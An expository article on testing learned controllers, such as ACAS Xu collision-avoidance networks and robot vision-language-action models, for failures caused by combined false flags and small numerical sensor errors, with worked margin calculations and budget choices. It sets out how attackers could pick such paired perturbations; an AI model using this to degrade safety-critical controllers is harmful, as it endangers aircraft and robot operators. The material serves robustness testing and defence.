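# Adversarial robustness of learned controllers to combined discrete and numerical input changes

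## Learned controllers, mixed inputs and failures that need two changes

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions in a system that keeps running, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or a robot. It is adversarially robust to the extent that its actions stay safe when something alters its inputs within a stated limit. Many controllers take both discrete inputs, which have separate values (a mode flag, a category or a word), and numerical inputs, which vary continuously (a distance, a speed or a pixel value). A wrong flag and a slightly wrong distance may each be harmless alone but produce an unsafe action together. This is a joint failure, and tests that alter one kind of input at a time can miss it.

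Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, call the controller a policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of each action a in state s, and distinguish the environment's true state from the observation the controller receives. They list five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Joint failures, as defined here, come from altered observations. The controller must also work in a closed loop, where its output depends on the current state and affects the next one. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop control, where the output depends only on the time step.

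### The inputs of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the most convenient example, because researchers have studied neural-network versions of it for years and its inputs mix the two kinds plainly. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven state variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder (ρ);
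- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading (θ);
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own (ψ);
- the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed (two variables);
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (τ);
- the previous advisory, which is the last instruction the system gave.

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The previous advisory is a discrete input because it takes the same five values. The distance, the two angles and the two speeds are numerical inputs.

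The original system is a table of scores that engineers computed in advance with dynamic programming. It took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still more than 2 gigabytes after they shrank it by a factor of 180, which was too much for certified avionics. Julian and colleagues therefore trained networks to imitate it. A single large network reproduced the table well but took 50 times as long to give an answer, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of τ and the previous advisory. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists five previous advisories and nine values of τ. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of such networks, each network has five inputs and five outputs.

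The previous advisory selects which network in the array is used and is not an input to any of them. A discrete change to the advisory therefore sends the same five numbers to a different network. The vertical time τ also selects the network, although it is a continuous physical quantity. A small error in τ near the boundary between two of its nine discrete values switches the network just as a wrong advisory would, so a tester has to state whether a change in τ counts as discrete or numerical.

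The previous advisory strongly affects the output by design. Julian and colleagues show that when it is "weak right", the policy favours right turns, which avoids a reversal. *Reluplex* checked whether "clear of conflict" was ever the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was distant and much slower. It was in 35 networks, although it never should be. The developers later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

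One rule in the system explicitly joins the two kinds of input. If the previous advisory was a turn and the straight-line paths of the two aircraft would bring them within 4,000 feet of each other, the system subtracts a penalty from the score of "clear of conflict", so that it does not end an alert too early. Julian and colleagues took this penalty out of the training data and applied it to the networks' outputs afterwards. Suppose the true previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the paths would pass 4,200 feet apart. A false previous advisory of "weak right" does not trigger the penalty by itself, because 4,200 feet is above the threshold. A distance error that reduces the projected gap to 3,900 feet does not trigger it either, because the previous advisory was not a turn. Because the rule joins a flag and a number with "and", it takes both errors to trigger the penalty. The aircraft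 may then turn for no reason, depending on the other scores, which also shift when the network changes. The safety rule determines whether a needless turn counts as unsafe.

The networks are research models. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe the certified tables, one for each previous advisory, as the logic used in operation in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use HCAS, a related open-source, proof-of-concept horizontal system. The previous advisory in HCAS also takes five values, but both speeds are fixed at 200 feet per second, so a test on HCAS leaves out speed errors.

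A second example is the vision-language-action model, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The words are discrete inputs and the pixel values are numerical ones. This controller has far more of both than ACAS Xu. A ten-word instruction has ten places for a discrete change, each with many possible replacements, and an image has many thousands of pixel values. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, lists this kind of robot control and autonomous driving as fields where attacks on perception create risks for control.

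### A false observation of an unchanged state

In all these cases, the change affects what the controller observes but not the true state. If a faulty sensor reports the intruder as 500 feet farther away than it is, the correct advisory is still the same. The tester can therefore judge the controller's output by applying the safety rule to the true state, whatever the controller observed.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that moves from state to state and gives a reward at each step. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary that, at each step, shows the controller a false state from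 a permitted set. The controller acts on the false state, and the system then moves on from the true one. In their example, a car plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

In symbols the model is (S, A, B, R, p, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions, R is the reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ from s after action a, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. These five make up the ordinary process. The addition is B(s), the set of false states the adversary may present when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν with ν(s) in B(s), and the controller draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). For a fixed controller, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies

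V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears in one place only, inside the policy. The transition and the reward both use the true s.

Two related models differ on this point. In a robust Markov decision process, the environment itself changes, as when a part is heavier than expected, and the controller observes it correctly. In a partially observable one, the controller receives imperfect observations, but these follow fixed probabilities and are not chosen by an adversary to do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, while an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, theirs may have no such policy, deterministic or random. In one three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns no reward with one, while a policy that acts at random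 still earns some.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) builds on the model and takes the permitted set B(s) to be all states within a distance ε of the true one, as it notes most related work does. The model's definition of B(s) does not require this purely numerical limit, and the same equations apply to a set that also includes states with wrong flags.

### Budget, unsafe action and margin

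The accurate observation is (c, x), where c lists the discrete inputs and x the numerical ones, and the altered observation is (c′, x′). An alteration is within the budget (d, ε) if c′ differs from c in at most d places and x′ lies within ε of x in a stated norm, which is a measure of the size of a shift. A common choice is the L∞ norm, the largest shift in any single numerical input. It makes sense only after the tester has put feet, radians and feet per second on a common scale.

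The single-change tests search over discrete changes alone (ε = 0) or numerical changes alone (d = 0). Their results are comparable with those of a joint search only if the rest of the budget stays the same. In the ACAS Xu array with τ held fixed, d can be at most 1, and this reaches four other networks. If the tester counts τ as discrete too, d = 1 reaches 12 of the other 44 networks and d = 2 reaches all of them. *Reluplex* includes a robustness test with five input points and L∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.1, which covers only numerical changes because it stays within one of the networks.

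An unsafe action is one that breaks a stated safety rule in the true state. Many studies use a looser criterion; *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), for example, counts any change of action as a successful attack. This criterion can include changes that matter little. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports altered inputs that changed an ACAS Xu network's advisory, but domain experts dismissed them as border cases of little importance. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. Altering its numerical inputs changed the action at nearly every step but had a relatively small effect on power consumption. When they aimed only at actions in the opposite direction, discharging where the controller would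 have charged, the effect more than doubled with alterations of similar size.

To target a group of actions, Broda-Milian and colleagues subtract the highest score in that group from the score of the original action. The margin is similar but uses the safety rule instead of a target group. It is the highest score among the safe actions minus the highest score among the unsafe ones. When the margin is negative, the controller chooses an unsafe action. The sign needs care with ACAS Xu, because the controller chooses the action with the highest score in Julian and colleagues' work but the one with the lowest score in *Reluplex*.

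The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the controller switches from one action to another. Near it, the two best scores are almost equal, and Julian and colleagues found little difference between them for many states in the ACAS Xu table. The networks also match the table least well where boundaries are dense. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the 45 networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states where it calls for a turn. A mismatch with the table is not necessarily unsafe, but it shows where to look for unsafe actions.

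### Two strengths of joint failure

"Neither change causes the failure alone" can mean two things, and the gap between them is wide enough to alter a test's headline number.

In the weaker sense, a joint failure involves one particular pair of changes. The controller acts safely on (c, x), (c′, x) and (c, x′), but unsafely on (c′, x′), so four evaluations are enough to check for it. In the stronger sense, a joint failure involves a whole budget of changes. The controller acts safely under every discrete change of at most d places by itself and every numerical change of at most ε by itself, but unsafely under some combination of the two within the same budget.

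The table gives outcomes for two invented encounters. The true previous advisory is "weak left", and for simplicity the budget allows two false advisories and one distance error.

| Previous advisory observed | Distance observed | Encounter A | Encounter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak left (true) | true | safe | safe |
| weak left (true) | too long | safe | safe |
| weak right | true | safe | safe |
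| strong right | true | safe | unsafe |
| weak right | too long | unsafe | unsafe |
| strong right | too long | safe | unsafe |

In both encounters, "weak right" and the distance error cause a failure only when combined, so each encounter contains a joint failure in the weaker sense. Only encounter A contains one in the stronger sense. In encounter B, the false "strong right" causes a failure by itself, so a search over discrete changes would have found that the controller is unsafe there.

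Every state with a failure of the stronger kind also has one of the weaker kind, since all the single changes are harmless, including the two that make up the failing pair. The reverse does not hold, so the weaker kind is at least as common, and the difference grows with the number of options. A crude calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose that the true observation is safe, that there are k possible discrete changes and m possible numerical ones, and that each altered observation, single or combined, is unsafe with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance of a failure of the stronger kind is then

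(1 − q)^(k+m) × [1 − (1 − q)^(km)].

The first factor is the chance that every change is harmless on its own, so it shrinks with every option added. With q = 0.1, k = 4 (the number of false previous advisories in ACAS Xu) and four numerical shifts, 73 percent of states have a joint failure in the weaker sense and 35 percent in the stronger. With twenty shifts, the figures are more than 99 percent and 8 percent. Real controllers respond alike to similar inputs, so the independence assumption is false and these numbers are only an illustration. Still, two teams could test the same controller and accurately report shares that differ by a factor of ten if they used different senses of joint failure.

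The stronger kind is needed to judge whether separate tests of flags and numbers would have been enough, because it is the only kind that complete single-change tests would miss, while the weaker kind is needed to trace an accident to two recorded faults. To claim the stronger kind, a tester must show that no change to flags alone or numbers alone within the budget causes a failure. A search that finds no such change does not quite prove this. The claim also depends on the budget, because with a larger ε a numerical change alone may be enough, and the state is then no longer counted although the controller is no safer.

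### Attackers and coincidences

Both definitions apply whether an attacker chose the altered observation or two faults happened to coincide. Zhang and colleagues allow for both causes, since their adversary can also represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error.

According to Broda-Milian and colleagues, two communication protocols for energy equipment let an intruder on the local network capture and modify data in transit. In the strongest version of their attack, the intruder can also read the controller's parameters. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, distinguish subtle alterations of a sensor's input from spoofing and jamming, which feed the sensor false signals or block it. The rarity of a failing pair gives little protection against an attacker who can reach both kinds of input, because the attacker can search for such a pair beforehand.

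The risk from coincident faults depends on how often they occur together. If the previous advisory is wrong in one decision in 10,000, the distance is badly wrong in one in 1,000, and the two faults are independent, they coincide in one decision in ten million. At one decision per second, that is about once in 116 days of continuous operation for one aircraft, and about once a day across a fleet of a hundred. Most of these coincidences will occur in states where the pair does no harm, and one wrong advisory does not necessarily lead to a collision. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this estimate. If a single damaged data link corrupts both the advisory and the distance, the pair can occur as often as the link fails.

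## Why joint failures lie near decision boundaries

The margin is zero at a decision boundary between a safe and an unsafe action. An incorrect flag or a shift in the numerical inputs can reduce the margin. In the simplest kind of joint failure, neither change eliminates the margin by itself, but the two together do. For a linear controller, a short algebraic derivation gives the exact condition for this failure.

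### The linear case

Suppose that, for each value c of the discrete input, the controller scores every action with a linear function of the numerical inputs x. As long as the best safe action and the best unsafe action stay the same, the margin is linear too:

g_c(x) = b_c + w_c·x.

Here b_c is an offset and w_c holds one weight for each numerical input. Both may depend on c.

Let each numerical input move by at most ε. A shift of δ in input i changes the margin by δ times the weight wᵢ, so the most harmful shift has size ε and goes against the sign of the weight. It costs ε|wᵢ|. The inputs can all move at once, so the largest numerical loss is

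N = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A discrete change from c to c′ costs D = g_c(x) − g_c′(x). If the weights stay the same, D is just the difference between the two offsets, and the two changes together cost D + N. Call the starting margin m. The controller withstands the discrete change if m is above D and the numerical change if m is above N, and it fails under both if m is below D + N. A joint failure therefore needs

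max(D, N) < m < D + N.

When m equals D + N exactly, the two scores tie, and the outcome depends on how the controller breaks ties.

This band of margins is as wide as the smaller of the two losses. If changing the flag reduces the margin by 0.6 and changing the numbers reduces it by 0.01, the band is only 0.01 wide, and testing flag changes alone would find nearly every failure. The band is widest, relative to the total loss, when the two kinds of change reduce the margin equally. The number of states in the band depends on how the controller's margins are distributed (see the section on prevalence).

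If the budget allows several discrete changes, D is the effect of the worst one, and the band describes joint failures in the stronger sense. For the weaker sense, D and N are the effects of one particular flag change and one particular numerical shift. The formula also assumes separate limits for flags and numbers. If they share a budget, using more of it on one leaves less for the other, so the upper end of the band falls.

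**Example A.** The margin is 1.0, the weights are (1, 0.5) and ε is 0.3, so N = 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. A false flag leaves a margin of 0.4, so D = 0.6. The band runs from 0.6 to 1.05 and includes 1.0. The numerical change alone leaves a margin of 0.55, and both changes together leave −0.05. This failure depends on the norm, which here limits each input separately. If ε limited the straight-line length of the whole shift instead, the largest numerical loss would be 0.3 × √1.25, or about 0.34, and the controller would stay safe with a margin of about 0.06.

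**Example B.** From the same starting point, a different false flag reduces the margin by only 0.2, to 0.8, but also changes the weights to (2, 1). With these weights, numerical changes within the same limit can reduce the margin by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 instead of 0.45, so it ends at −0.1. Adding the separate losses of 0.2 and 0.45 would have predicted a safe margin of 0.35.

| Margin | Example A | Example B |
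|---|---|---|
| True inputs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst numerical change alone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Discrete change alone | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both, predicted by adding the separate losses | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Both, actual | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The general condition uses the numerical loss under the true flag, N_c, at the lower end and the loss under the false flag, N_c′, at the upper end:

max(D, N_c) < m < D + N_c′.

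A discrete change can thus have little effect by itself, or even raise the margin, and still make the controller more sensitive to numerical changes. For example, suppose a flag raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.2 but triples the original weights. Numerical changes can then lower the margin by 1.35, to −0.15.

A flag that does less damage alone can therefore cause a joint failure that a more damaging flag does not. Suppose both flags belong to the same controller and the starting margin is 1.08. The flag from example A lowers the margin by 0.6, and after the numerical change the margin is 0.03, which is still safe. The flag from example B lowers it by only 0.2, but after the numerical change the margin is −0.02. A search that picked the most harmful flag first and then looked for a numerical shift would miss this failure.

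Example B is the expected case in the ACAS Xu array because the design does not force the separate networks to have equal slopes.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Part of the argument does not depend on linearity. In a joint failure, the controller acts safely on (c′, x) and unsafely on (c′, x′). If the numbers move gradually from x to x′ while the false flag stays in place, the action must switch from safe to unsafe at some point. Every joint failure in a controller with separate actions therefore has a decision boundary within ε of the true numbers.

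That boundary is the one under the false flag, and the boundary under the true flag may be much farther away. In example A, every numerical input would have to move by 0.67 to reach the boundary under the true flag, which is more than twice the budget, but only by 0.27 under the false flag. For ACAS Xu, a tester has to look near the boundaries of the networks that a false advisory would select, as well as those of the network in use.

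For a nonlinear network, if the margin under flag c′ falls by at most L per unit of numerical change, a joint failure requires a margin of at most εL after the discrete change. For large networks, the smallest L that anyone can prove is usually much higher than the slopes at typical inputs, so this limit rules out fewer states than one would like.

The weights measured at a single point are less reliable. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The margin of such a network is linear only within a region where the same units are active and the same two actions lead. A flag can push a unit close to its threshold without activating it, and a numerical shift can then do the rest. Take a margin with one such unit,

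g = 1 − 6 × max(0, x + 0.6c − 0.7),

where the true inputs are c = 0 and x = 0, the false flag is c = 1 and ε is 0.3. The unit's input is −0.7 at the true observation, −0.4 after the numerical change and −0.1 after the discrete one. It stays inactive in all three cases, so the margin remains exactly 1. With both changes the unit's input is 0.2, and the margin drops to −0.2.

Here D and N are both zero, and the linear formula predicts no joint failure at any margin. The slope is also zero at the true observation and after the flag change, so a search that follows the slope has no direction to follow from either point. The unit works as an "and", like the penalty in ACAS Xu. In a nonlinear network, then, a joint failure requires a nearby boundary under the false flag, while a small margin at the true observation is a useful sign but not a requirement.

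Because the controller is nonlinear, the worst numerical shift can lie between the extremes of the permitted range, so testing only the extremes is not enough. Nonlinearity also means that proving robustness to flag changes and to numerical changes separately does not prove robustness to both together (see the section on certificates).

### Why obstacles force a boundary

Training cannot always make a controller's actions vary smoothly everywhere, because avoiding an obstacle can require an abrupt boundary. Suppose a vehicle approaches a block in the middle of the road. It should steer left from the left side and right from the right side. If the steering angle varies continuously with position, it must be zero somewhere in between, and from there the vehicle drives straight at the block.

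This argument fails if the controller always passes on the left. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves when a continuous controller cannot avoid collisions this way. Consider starting positions that form a loop around the obstacle, with a goal region on one side of it. A continuous controller moves the loop without tearing it, and the loop must end up inside the goal region. It cannot shrink to fit there without passing over the obstacle, so at least one starting position leads to a collision, whatever the training method. If the vehicle always starts on the same side of the obstacle, a safe continuous controller may exist, but it has to take the longer route from some starting positions.

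Zou and colleagues also tested this on a wheeled robot that moved at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from either side but hit it when it started from the centre. A policy that could jump from left to right avoided it from every starting position. In their simulations of a car, the starting positions that led to a collision spanned less than a centimetre, so few random tests started there and the continuous policy looked safe. These experiments changed the true starting position and kept the observations accurate. They show that such boundaries exist and are easy to miss, but they did not directly test the effect of false inputs.

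The underlying result, which predates learned controllers, is that no smooth control law can bring a system to its target from every starting point in a bounded region with obstacles. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) cites this as well known.

A similar problem affects robot controllers that turn random noise into movements, as many vision-language-action models do. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, consider a state where the safe actions form separate groups, such as left and right, with forbidden actions in between. If the action varies continuously with the noise and the controller sometimes goes left and sometimes right, it must also sometimes produce a forbidden action. Let W be the width of the forbidden strip around each safe group and L the fastest rate at which the action changes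 with the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the controller picks both sides equally often, their lower bound on the share of forbidden actions is 1 − 2Φ(−W/L), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For W/L = 0.1, this is about 8 percent.

Soh and Lim assume that the controller knows the true state, so these failures can occur without false input. They suggest choosing the side with a discrete decision before the continuous part computes the movement. Avoiding the gap then depends on the part that makes the decision. If that part takes the written instruction as input, changing a word can also change the side it picks.

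### How small errors trap a controller at the boundary

A controller that switches abruptly between left and right avoids the collision from the centre, as long as its position readings are accurate. Near the switching point, a small error can reverse its choice. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) shows how this affects policies trained with PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, in two simulated problems.

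In one problem, the controller has to move a point around a circle to a target. The PPO policy goes clockwise from the upper half and counterclockwise from the lower half. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, a point that started directly opposite the target was still stuck there after four seconds. In the other problem, a vehicle has to pass an obstacle while moving forward at a constant speed, and a DQN policy chooses one of five sideways speeds. With noise of 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line and crashed when it started on the line.

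The vehicle crashes because the policy repeatedly steers in the wrong direction. When the vehicle is slightly left of the line but appears to be on the right, the policy steers right, back toward the line. Once the vehicle has crossed the line, an error in the other direction makes the policy steer left. An adversary can continue this as long as the error it may add is larger than the distance the vehicle moves sideways in one control step. Shorter steps reduce that distance, so an arbitrarily small error is enough if the steps are short enough.

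Far from the obstacle, left and right are both safe, so either action passes a test that checks one decision at a time. The harm comes from alternating between them, which the later section on whole runs covers. As the vehicle gets closer, only one side remains within reach. The boundary between left and right then separates a safe action from an unsafe one, and the margin analysis applies.

An earlier paper, *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021), found the same pattern with a systematic search. The search worked backwards from the unsafe states using a known model of the system, and queried the controller only at selected observations. In one example, an object descends towards a wide obstacle and can move up to 1.2 units sideways per step, but its measured sideways position can be off by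 1 unit. The search found collisions for all four controllers tested, three hand-written rules and one neural network. The adversarial scenarios usually lay near the decision boundary, where the object wavered until physical disturbances alone could push it into the obstacle.

Failures usually lie near decision boundaries, though another example from the same work is an exception. A voltage converter switches between two modes, and its dynamics push it towards the switching boundary. In ten simulations with random errors, it slid along the boundary and reached its target voltage safely. The failure that the search found tended to avoid the boundary. Staying near a boundary is dangerous in front of an obstacle, but it was part of the converter's normal operation. Boundaries are still a good place to start testing, although not every failing run will necessarily pass close to one.

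The errors in these controllers' inputs were numerical, and none of the controllers received a false discrete input. In the study by Yang and Ozay, numerical disturbances also acted on the system itself.

### A memory of the last choice

The controllers in these examples choose actions using only the latest observation. Yang and Ozay use a system with six states to show what memory can add. States 3 and 4 call for opposite actions but can produce the same observation. A controller without memory responds to that observation the same way in both states, so it must get one wrong. If the system starts in state 1 or 2, a controller with memory can use the earlier observation to tell whether the system is now in state 3 or 4. Memory does not help if the system starts in state 3 or 4, because there is no earlier observation to use.

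The 2022 method, HyRL, applies this idea to the choice of side. It relies on hysteresis, the principle by which a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small fluctuations around 20 change nothing. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary policy and find the critical points, from which a small change in position sends the system in opposite directions.
2. Divide the states at these points into two sets, one for each direction.
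3. Extend each set past the critical points by running the system backwards in time, so that the two sets overlap.
4. Train a separate policy on each extended set.
5. Store the active policy in a variable q, which is 0 or 1, and switch only when the system leaves the set that belongs to that policy.

In the circle problem, one set covers the angles from 0 to 1.13π and the other covers 0.87π to 2π. They overlap by 0.26π, or about 0.8 radians, so a measurement error of 0.1 radians cannot make the controller switch back and forth. In tests with the same noise, the new controllers reached their targets from the starting points where PPO got stuck and DQN crashed. The protection holds only if the overlap is wider than the error. In the obstacle problem, the tests showed only that the overlap was at least 0.11, while the noise was 0.1.

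De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, extended the method to several obstacles. Their controller receives its distance and angle to the target and a small overhead image of its surroundings. Two discrete memory variables store the side on which to pass and the obstacle to deal with next. They compared it with an ordinary PPO policy in two environments, with eight and ten obstacles, under four conditions: accurate measurements, errors in position, errors in orientation, and smaller errors in both. The PPO policy got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starting points even with accurate measurements, and from many more with errors. MultiHyRL reached the target in every run, although its routes were usually slightly longer than the PPO policy's when the measurements were accurate.

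The errors in these tests reversed direction at every sampling interval. This pattern is harmful near a boundary, but it was not optimised to attack this controller. The obstacles were far enough apart that only one was in the controller's view at a time. The image changed only because the reported position and orientation changed, and the study did not test image errors such as blur. HyRL and MultiHyRL therefore provide evidence only about simulated controllers under numerical changes.

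### What a false memory can do

The variable q prevents small numerical errors from reversing the choice, but it is also a discrete input to the decision. The noise in the MultiHyRL tests changed the vehicle's measured state but never the memory stored in q. A simplified version of the switching rule shows what a false value of q could do.

Let y be the sideways position, positive to the left. A controller whose stored choice is "left" keeps steering left while the reported y is above −0.2, and one whose stored choice is "right" keeps steering right while the reported y is below 0.2. These ranges overlap by 0.4, and the reported y is off by at most 0.1. Suppose the vehicle is at y = 0.25 with "left" stored, 0.4 in front of an obstacle that extends from y = −0.5 to y = 0.5. It can move sideways as fast as it moves forward, so it can move at most 0.4 sideways before reaching the obstacle. That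 is enough to pass on the left, which takes 0.25, but not on the right, which takes 0.75.

| Memory | Reported y | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| left (true) | 0.25 (true) | left | safe |
| left (true) | 0.15 | left | safe |
| right (false) | 0.25 (true) | memory resets, then left | safe |
| right (false) | 0.15 | right | unsafe |

With an accurate position, the controller corrects the false memory, because y = 0.25 is outside the region for passing on the right. The position error makes the vehicle appear to be inside that region, which prevents the correction. The error needs to last only until the vehicle has moved 0.05 to the right. After that, the true position is inside the overlap, and the false memory persists without further error.

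The linear formula predicts the same result. The margin for steering left is y + 0.2 when the memory is "left" and y − 0.2 when it is "right", so D = 0.4 and N = 0.1. At y = 0.25, the margin is 0.45, which is in the band from 0.4 to 0.5. The joint failures lie between y = 0.2 and y = 0.3, provided the vehicle is so close to the obstacle that only the left side is open.

Without memory, a controller that switches at y = 0 could be made to fail between y = 0 and y = 0.1 by a position error alone. With memory, the failure requires a change to the memory as well. This makes the controller more robust to sensor noise, but it helps less against an attacker who can also write to the memory. A test of numerical errors alone would miss the remaining vulnerability.

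The previous advisory in ACAS Xu works much like q, since it discourages the system from reversing a turn it has just ordered. A tester should treat any such memory as a discrete input, even when the controller stores it internally instead of reading it from a sensor. A false memory can also last longer than a false reading, because the next measurement replaces the reading.

### Later controllers that remember a choice

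Newer robot controllers use variants of the same idea. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, compute the passages between nearby obstacles and train one network to choose a passage and another to steer through it. The first network also receives its previous choice as input. In simulation, the controller succeeded in 96.5 percent of cases when the number of obstacles was one it had seen in training, and in 95.2 percent of cases on new maps. A simple rule that used the same passages without learning or memory succeeded in 79.2 and 66.7 percent, respectively. Memory explains at most part of this difference, because the rule also cannot learn which passage leads to a goal beyond the robot's field of view.

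During training, Peng and colleagues always supplied the previous choice that matched the demonstration. In operation, the network receives its own last choice, which may be wrong. The steering network also trained only with the matching passage, so it never saw the other network's mistakes. Training therefore did not prepare this controller for a false previous choice, and combining one with a shifted obstacle map would be a natural test for joint failures.

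Vision-language-action models often plan a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, in a single computation, because each computation takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), consecutive chunks need not be consistent, so the robot's movement can jump where they meet. A common remedy is to average the overlapping predictions, but the average of a path to the left and a path to the right can lead straight ahead. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) instead makes each new chunk compatible with the remaining actions of the previous one, while letting later actions respond to new observations. The remaining actions are a numerical record of the last choice, so a tester would count an error in them towards ε instead of d.

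A controller that sticks to its choice does not necessarily succeed more often. In *Topological Necessities* (2026), a controller that locked in the side on which it would pass a hole never switched routes in one task, while a lock based on geometric progress allowed 17 switches in one version of the controller and 26 in another. Yet locking in the side changed the success rate only slightly, from 1.3 points better in one run to 2.0 points worse in another.

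The number of possible choices also grows quickly with the number of obstacles. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) builds on a planner that considers both sides of every relevant obstacle, which gives 2ᴺ combinations for N obstacles, or 1,024 for ten. MultiHyRL avoids this growth by handling one obstacle at a time, which is possible because its obstacles are far apart. If a controller in a more crowded space stored its whole route in memory, there would be many more false memory values to test, each with its own decision boundaries.

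## Setting budgets and searching for joint failures

A tester must decide which false observations to allow before searching for one that causes a failure. This decision can affect the result as much as the search method does. For example, limits that are too narrow leave out errors that real sensors make.

### Which false observations to allow

For the discrete inputs, the tester needs both the number d and a list of which values may replace which. This list depends on the cause of the error. Suppose a system stores the five ACAS Xu advisories as the numbers 0 to 4, using three bits. One flipped bit can turn 0 (000) into 1 (001), 2 (010) or 4 (100), but turning it into 3 (011) takes two. An attacker who can rewrite the whole message can replace 0 with any of the other four values.

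For the numerical inputs, the tester divides each shift by the largest error its sensor makes in normal use. Suppose these errors are 150 feet for distance, 2 degrees for an angle and 10 feet per second for speed. A shift of 75 feet, 2 degrees and 5 feet per second then becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), which has an L∞ size of 1. A budget of ε = 1 allows every sensor to be off by its largest normal error at the same time.

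The size of the real error can depend on the state. An error of 2 degrees in the angle to another aircraft moves its apparent position sideways by about 35 feet at a distance of 1,000 feet and about 350 feet at 10,000 feet. If the controller reads positions instead of angles, the limit on sideways position error should grow with distance.

Finally, the tester removes combinations that could not occur or that the system would reject. For example, if the system discards any distance reading that differs by more than 1,000 feet from the value predicted a second earlier, the tester excludes those readings. This applies only if the deployed system runs the check.

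### Measures of distance for mixed data

Most work on mixed inputs concerns classifiers for tabular data, such as loan applications. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, count how many features change, because the features have very different scales. They rule out changes to features an attacker cannot alter, such as a patient's blood type, and combinations that are too improbable for the sample's class, such as a year of birth later than the year of death.

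Counting changes works well for a controller's discrete inputs, and d is such a count. It works less well for numerical inputs, because an error of one foot counts as much as an error of 1,000 feet. The sensor's error gives a more useful scale for numerical inputs.

*Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents M-Attack, which attacks classifiers under three limits on how much the input can change. The limits apply to the sum of all numerical shifts, the number of changed categories, and a mixed Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a change departs from the usual relationships between features. In the paper's example, changing an 18-year-old applicant's family status from "child" to "parent" is a single change but an implausible one.

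To compute the distance, they give each category its own column of zeros and ones and calculate the covariance matrix Σ of all the columns, numerical ones included. The distance of a change δ is then

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

The columns for one feature always add up to 1, so Σ has no ordinary inverse. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the directions in which the data vary most.

An invented example shows a difficulty with this distance. A car's controller reads a road-type flag (0 for town, 1 for motorway) and the car's speed. Half the data come from each kind of road. The mean speed is 12 metres per second in town and 30 on the motorway, with a standard deviation of 3 on both. The variance of the flag is 0.25, the variance of the speed is 90, and their covariance is 4.5.

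| Change, starting in town | Distance |
|---|---|
| Flag to "motorway" | 40 |
| Speed 18 metres per second too high | 36 |
| Both | 4 |

The two changes together are much "closer" than either one alone, because motorway speeds normally go with the motorway flag. A limit of 10 allows a search to make both changes but not either one alone. Any failure it finds would look joint in the stronger sense only because the limit excluded the single changes.

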